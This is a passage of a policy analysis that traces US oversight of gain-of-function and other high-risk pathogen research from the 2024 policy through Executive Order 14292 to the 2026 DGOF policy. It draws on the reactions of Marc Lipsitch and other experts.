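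Lipsitch's complaint was therefore accurate. The policy did not require anyone to name a project, publish an assessment, explain a refusal or release any information before the work began. A summary by type might have shown that the government was funding risky flu research, but it could not have shown whether a particular decision was sound. The policy lists reasons for discretion, including national security, laboratory security, trade secrets and the privacy of individuals. These justify removing some details from an assessment, but not withholding every assessment in full.

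HHS's record suggests it would not have volunteered much more. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS told other federal officials how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and how it was managing the risks. HHS did not report this more widely, although some of its officials favored sharing general information. GAO recommended that HHS publish key information about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work to ensure transparency.

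In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS disclose the makeup of its ePPP review group and how the group applied its criteria. HHS also neither agreed nor disagreed with that recommendation, and had not carried it out by December 2025. GAO's project data ended in 2024, so the audit is evidence of the department's practices under the old rules, not a test of the new policy.

### How the policy compared with the signatories' demands

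Lipsitch and his co-signatories got a good part of what they had asked for between July 2022 and October 2023.

| Demand | 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| Judge pandemic risk by the expected result, not the original pathogen | Adopted for Category 2 |
| Do not limit DURC rules to listed agents | Not adopted, though the list grew |
| Set a low threshold for "reasonably anticipated" | Adopted |
| End blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work | Largely adopted |
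| Make agencies explain in writing why they refer a project or not | Not adopted, but universities record their own decisions |
| Require evidence for claimed benefits | Partly adopted, as questions for reviewers |
| Publish assessments before work begins | Not adopted |
| Bind privately funded laboratories | Partly adopted |
| Oversee computational design tools | Voluntary only |

Sources disagree about whether the policy kept the P3CO exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. Zimmer and Mueller reported that it exempted both, while Epstein concludes that it ended the exemptions. Epstein's reading fits the text better. The policy describes such work as "typically" outside Category 2, because it rarely makes a pathogen more dangerous, but tells scientists to watch for results that would bring it in. In practice, though, some scientists might have gone on treating the work as exempt.

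Inglesby and colleagues had opposed basing the DURC rules on security lists, risk groups or containment levels, but the government used all three for Category 1. It followed their rules of thumb more closely. The guidance flags work meant to make a respiratory virus spread better between ferrets, and generally clears adapting viruses to laboratory animals to study disease. It is less strict than they wanted about combining genetic material from two pathogens. Its example involves two pathogens that could each cause a pandemic, whereas they wanted closer review if either was even moderately virulent or transmissible.

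The policy's referral rules clearly required universities to assess what their scientists reported and to tell the agency the result. But a scientist who saw no problem did not have to notify anyone. Agencies could ask for more information about any proposal, and OSTP could check a sample of the borderline cases that agencies had considered. These checks gave some protection against a scientist's mistaken judgment, but less than the signatories' proposal to have the experts who score grant applications also flag risky work.

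The policy's weakest part was its assessment of benefits. Under the guidance, reviewers are supposed to ask who would use the results and when, but nobody had to show that a health agency or vaccine manufacturer wanted them. GAO later found that this kind of research had advanced scientific knowledge, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The government also dropped a 2017 principle that any pathogen a project creates must be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein considers this the most important of the old principles. He argues that without it, scientists could create a virus that would probably never have threatened anyone otherwise, and defend the risk by saying that basic knowledge might someday be useful. He acknowledges that the requirement that benefits justify risks could still stop such a project. But that requirement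 is weaker than the clear path to a public health benefit that Lipsitch had insisted on three months earlier, so an A minus was generous by his own standard.

### Private money and computational tools

On July 23, Lipsitch, Inglesby and Anita Cicero defended the policy in a *New York Times* essay. They called the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). They wrote that the new policy was not perfect but offered "the most robust governance and clearest set of rules in the world" for this research, because it set concrete rules about whether and how such work could go ahead. Anyone planning to make a pathogen more lethal or transmissible in a way that could cause a severe outbreak would first need high-level federal approval.

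They wanted Congress to extend the policy to all PEPP research, whoever paid for it. The policy covered privately funded research only indirectly. Agencies with the legal power to do so would require American institutions that took federal money to confirm that they were overseeing their privately funded projects too. This was close to the signatories' second choice in 2023. But the policy listed only internal steps for these projects. A university committee would assess the risks, adopt a safety plan and report the number of studies each year. The policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions with no federal money for life sciences research to follow it.

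The MERS project would have faced a federal panel if NIH paid for it, but perhaps only a local committee if a foundation did. Zimmer and Mueller noted that stagnant federal budgets had already led some researchers to seek private funding, and that cryptocurrency magnates had put money into pandemic prevention. Nicholas Evans, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, was less troubled by the gap. He told them that the indirect approach "effectively limits" private work because NIH funding reaches so widely.

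According to Epstein, a binding rule for everyone would need new legislation or new regulations under an existing law. Congress had passed up one chance to legislate in December 2022, when it told OSTP to set a consistent policy for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens but limited the law to federally funded work.

The July essay also called for rules on computational tools, including artificial intelligence, that make it easier to create toxins and dangerous microbes. The 2024 policy's requirements did not cover research done entirely on computers. The policy encouraged institutions to assess models that could directly help someone design a PEPP, and the guidance suggested that scientists consider whether to publish such a model in full, in part or not at all. Laboratory rules do not work well for these tools because people can build them without handling a pathogen, and anyone with a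 copy can use them anywhere.

Epstein identified a related gap in the laboratory rules. They covered changes to existing pathogens and the revival of extinct ones, but not pathogens built from scratch, which AI design tools might eventually make possible. He thought small changes in wording would fix this. Those changes would bring the making of such a pathogen under review, but not the tool used to design it.

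### How other experts judged it

Inglesby called the policy "a big and important step forward", while Evans saw "a moderate shift". Some of the scientists who had worried most about overregulation were also fairly positive. Gigi Gronvall was "cautiously optimistic", though she said its success would depend on how health officials interpreted the rules. She liked that the policy recognized that some research is urgent in a crisis, such as the bird flu outbreak then under way. In an emergency, the head of a department could suspend reviews of research on a particular pathogen for 180 days at a time.

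Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist at Emory University, found the wider scope "reasonable". But she said the instructions for assessing some experiments were ambiguous, which made it hard to predict how different universities and officials would apply them. She expected more reviews and delays. The 90-day target offered some reassurance, but agencies had to meet it only where practicable.

Others had wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments. The MERS example shows why, since the agency that found the project worth funding would also make the final decision on whether it was safe enough to fund. Lowen, however, was relieved that the government had not created a new review body, because she thought one might make the process unwieldy.

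Congress was considering a version of the idea in the Risky Research Review Act of 2024, which proposed a board to review high-risk research. The Pandora Report (2024), a biodefense newsletter, quotes Gregory Koblentz, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, who called the original bill "deeply flawed". They objected to its vague definition of high-risk research, its reach into funding decisions and the board's composition. A better-designed board might avoid these objections. Members of both chambers introduced bills for an independent board in March 2025.

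The 2024 policy never took full effect. In May 2025, as the transition year ended, President Trump ordered OSTP to replace it, so nobody learned whether it would have caught more dangerous projects, or delayed as many harmless ones as Lowen feared. Lipsitch still thought highly of it in 2026, when he told Mounk, "It was a very good policy." This time the flaw he mentioned was the difficulty of regulating research that the federal government does not fund, rather than secrecy.

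## How has Lipsitch judged the Trump administration's 2025 order and 2026 policy?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025. In the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous experiments with too little oversight and of paying for life-science research in China. The order created a new category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. This is research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, that could have "significant societal consequences", and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

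- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening the immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other protection, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an extinct or eradicated agent.

The list is almost identical to the seven effects in the 2012 DURC rules, which used them to decide which projects needed review. The order instead applied them to any infectious agent and used them to decide what the government would stop funding.

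Within the United States, agencies had to suspend DGOF research at least until a new policy was ready, although an agency head could make exceptions and report them to OSTP. Abroad, the order ended funding for DGOF research in "countries of concern" such as China and in any country without adequate oversight. It also ended funding there for other life-science research that could reasonably threaten public health or security. Under the terms of future grants, an institution that broke the rules could immediately lose its federal funding and could be barred from life-science grants for up to five years. A violation by one scientist could count as a violation by the scientist's employer.

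OSTP had 120 days, until early September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy, and missed the deadline by almost eleven months. That September, Britschgi (2025) reported in *Reason* that biosafety advocates who had been optimistic about the administration now feared it was backtracking.

Lipsitch liked most of what the order set out to do. According to Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, he agreed with four steps mentioned in the order: stricter enforcement, more transparency, a clearer account of which research it covered, and an effort to include privately funded work. Had the Bush or Biden administration written it, he said, "I would be 95% supportive." He worried about how the Trump administration would carry it out, given its cuts to research funding and the health agencies. Other experts thought the wording was so vague and broad that it could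 curtail useful, low-risk studies.

All four steps were instructions for a policy that OSTP had yet to write. The definition of DGOF research, however, took effect immediately.

### The halted tuberculosis studies

NIH stopped accepting new applications for DGOF research on May 7, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18 NIH ended its support for DGOF projects in the foreign countries covered by the order, including collaborations that involved no NIH money, and suspended all other DGOF projects it supported. Scientists had until June 30 to report any projects that met the definition and that NIH had not already identified, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

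By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It added that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had reported another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

Memoli had overruled his own staff. NIH explained why in a social media post, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. The director's office had asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for every project that could meet the definition. The institute's staff made the list, then removed the projects they decided were not DGOF research. NIH called that step inappropriate. Memoli told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and the coming White House policy would determine which projects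 qualified. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe.

The order's text does not fully support NIH's explanation. It called for suspending DGOF research, not everything that might qualify as such, and it allowed exceptions. Somebody had to judge which projects met the definition, and the institute's staff were well placed to do it. A broad pause would be easier to defend if it had been short. But when the new policy came out more than a year later, NIH said that 40 projects would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. The tuberculosis bacterium spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually think it could cause the kind of dangerous epidemic the order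 was meant to prevent. Other halted projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards were listed because of the outcome concerning drug resistance and detection. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. The researchers wanted to find new targets for drugs and vaccines, and some were trying to weaken the bacterium. The group said the resistance being studied already exists in nature, and that tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year.

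An experiment that produces a drug-resistant strain fits the wording of that outcome, and such a strain could be dangerous. But the definition also requires significant societal consequences. Experts would have to judge whether a given tuberculosis study could have them, and Memoli's instruction postponed that judgment. The list also included much work that Lipsitch and his co-signatories had expected would not need even enhanced review under the rules they supported in 2023.

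In May 2026 Lipsitch told Mounk that the halted studies included some that no reasonable person would say risked causing a pandemic. Some were kinds of work that scientists had done for decades, he said, and were "simply not what any of us have been concerned about". He named no particular project, and he allowed that others on the list might raise legitimate concerns. He thought dangerous gain-of-function research would now be very hard to fund, but that policy had shifted toward "collateral damage" to research with no plausible risk. He repeated his 95% verdict on the order, with the same reservation about who had issued it. He also said that some of the people behind the 2024 policy had helped to develop the order.

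### What the 2026 policy forbids

The White House finally released the new policy on July 28, 2026. The 12-page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the order's seven outcomes but widens the definition of DGOF. Research now counts if it has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes, even if nobody intends it. The definition no longer requires the work to make an agent more harmful or transmissible. It covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or other organism, or spoil food, water or equipment. It also includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. These could in theory threaten all living things, though 虎嗅网 notes that some scientists think a ban is premature.

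The policy bars federal funding for all DGOF research. Work is potential DGOF research if it "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with significant negative consequences for society. An agency may fund that work only after an independent third-party review body has examined it to make sure it is not DGOF research.

The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposed project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. An official at the university certifies the application under penalty of law. If there is any doubt, a university committee helps the scientist analyze the project's risks and benefits, as under the 2024 policy. If an agency then considers paying for the project, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan, which must include any changes needed to keep the experiments from becoming DGOF research. The review body should give its recommendation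 within 90 days, or 30 for some public emergencies and national security projects.

The MERS project from the 2024 guidance would probably get no federal money, because its researchers expect some altered viruses to spread more easily and such a virus could overwhelm hospitals. The researchers could try again with experiments designed not to produce such a virus, and the review body would judge whether the changes were enough.

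If funded research unexpectedly looks like DGOF research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report it can bring the order's penalties, including up to five years without federal life-science funding. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

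The policy is stricter than the order on research in countries of concern. It bars federal funding for any life-science research there, whereas the order had stopped only work that was DGOF or could reasonably pose a threat. The policy is looser on research in other countries with inadequate oversight. DGOF research remains barred there, as it is everywhere, but an agency may fund other research that could pose a threat if it first assesses the danger and the institution's ability to manage it.

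The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed computationally, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). OSTP will also convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. This falls well short of the rules on computational tools that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Cicero called for in 2024.

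Privately funded work faces more scrutiny but is not banned. A university that receives federal life-science money must identify DGOF and potential DGOF research funded by others and report it every year to its main federal funder. The government will treat those reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so the public may never see them. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal money later.

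According to a footnote, stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, and a working group will explore how to manage the risks of private work. The order had required OSTP to develop and implement a strategy for private work by the start of November 2025, and to send the president a legislative proposal for any powers it lacked.

### Too permissive or too restrictive?

Lipsitch was less enthusiastic about the policy than he had been about the order. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". According to the Chinese translation, he also worried that the vague wording would hold back research with almost no risk of causing disease. The article does not identify the clauses he had in mind, but several could be read either permissively or restrictively.

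The policy's reach depends largely on what counts as "significant negative societal consequences". One example it gives is an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function, which is close to the kind of threat that concerned Lipsitch and his co-signatories in 2023. But the policy also counts trade losses in an important farm commodity and "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous. The test is only whether the research "could" have these effects. A cautious agency might refuse ordinary work on a crop disease, while a lenient one might decide that hardly any single experiment could affect society on that scale.

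The boundary between banned research and research that needs review is also unclear. The policy doesn't define how large a "substantial risk" is. It defines "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, the low threshold Lipsitch supported in 2023 for deciding which projects would get a closer look. Now scientists also need to know where a non-trivial likelihood ends and a substantial risk begins, because a project judged to pose a substantial risk gets no federal money.

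Under another footnote, reviewers should weigh research's contribution to vaccines or treatments against its possible harm. If they do this while deciding whether a project is DGOF research, they could let a dangerous experiment past the ban because it promises a vaccine, which is the danger Inglesby and colleagues saw in exempting vaccine work. Otherwise, the footnote would have very little effect, since the policy's first page rules out the most dangerous research "in any circumstance". The policy is also inconsistent about potential DGOF research. One table permits it after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan says that the plan is not a way to allow it.

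Enforcement could also be too weak or too harsh. If a scientist declares a project harmless, the review body will look at it only if the funding agency disagrees or an audit selects it. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year but does not have to audit any, so an overconfident scientist could escape review, as under the older rules. A scientist worried about losing funding for five years for missing a dangerous result might flag every project as doubtful or leave the field.

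### Bhattacharya's case and his critics

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said the policy fulfilled a promise he made at his confirmation hearing. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and stressed its "independent, top-down assessments". He also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work, according to 虎嗅网.

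He has a good point about conflicts of interest, since both P3CO and the 2024 policy left key decisions to the agency that wanted to fund the project. A ban also means reviewers don't have to judge vague promises about future benefits, if they read the footnote on vaccines narrowly.

But the new review body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. The policy leaves unclear whether an agency may fund a project against the body's advice.

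Bhattacharya also promised transparency. The review body must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. The order had gone further, calling for a public source of information about the research programs and awards, including suspended ones where the law allowed, but the policy doesn't describe one.

Gronvall told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases. She said researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will do, which is why they run it. She argued that previous administrations had tried to keep such controls from hindering the fight against disease, but that this one treats scientists as the enemy and is betting that no serious outbreak will occur during its term.

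The policy's text does not support her claim about motive. It states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and it allows faster review in a declared emergency. Her point about prediction is stronger than it was in 2023, when virologists raised it against the advisory board, because a scientist can now lose funding for failing to recognize a result that nobody anticipated.

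The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had supported the board's proposals in 2023, so its criticism does not come from a general dislike of oversight. ASM (2026) said the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties are high, and the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research is "ambiguous as written". It objected that the policy labels some research dangerous even though scientists had followed existing safety rules, and warned that stopping this research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

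Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP for its article *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to American standards. In the United States, he would rather the government invested in safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness. Training might do more than better facilities to address Lipsitch's concern about human error.

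### After July 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance for universities, so both were due by late November 2026. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December, and the review body's members do not appear to have been publicly named. Lipsitch does not seem to have commented on the policy again. The delay matters most to the scientists whose work NIH halted in 2025. Their projects stay suspended until the guidance and the review process are in place, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees.

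In August, NIH (2026) proposed a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards while reducing bureaucracy for low-risk research. The public comment period closed on October 19. The policy would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, which Lipsitch and his co-signatories had suggested in 2023 as a model for extending oversight to privately funded projects.

GAO describes one of several bills introduced in Congress, a Senate bill of February 2025 that would deny federal research grants to institutions that make certain pathogens, such as influenza viruses and coronaviruses, more infectious, transmissible or harmful. Because the whole institution would lose its eligibility, the bill could discourage even privately funded experiments at any university that depends on federal grants.

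Under the March 2025 bills, an independent board would review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. The 2026 policy does not clearly give its review body the power to approve funding. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters sponsored one version of the bills, the Risky Research Review Act. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. None would apply to laboratories that take no federal money.
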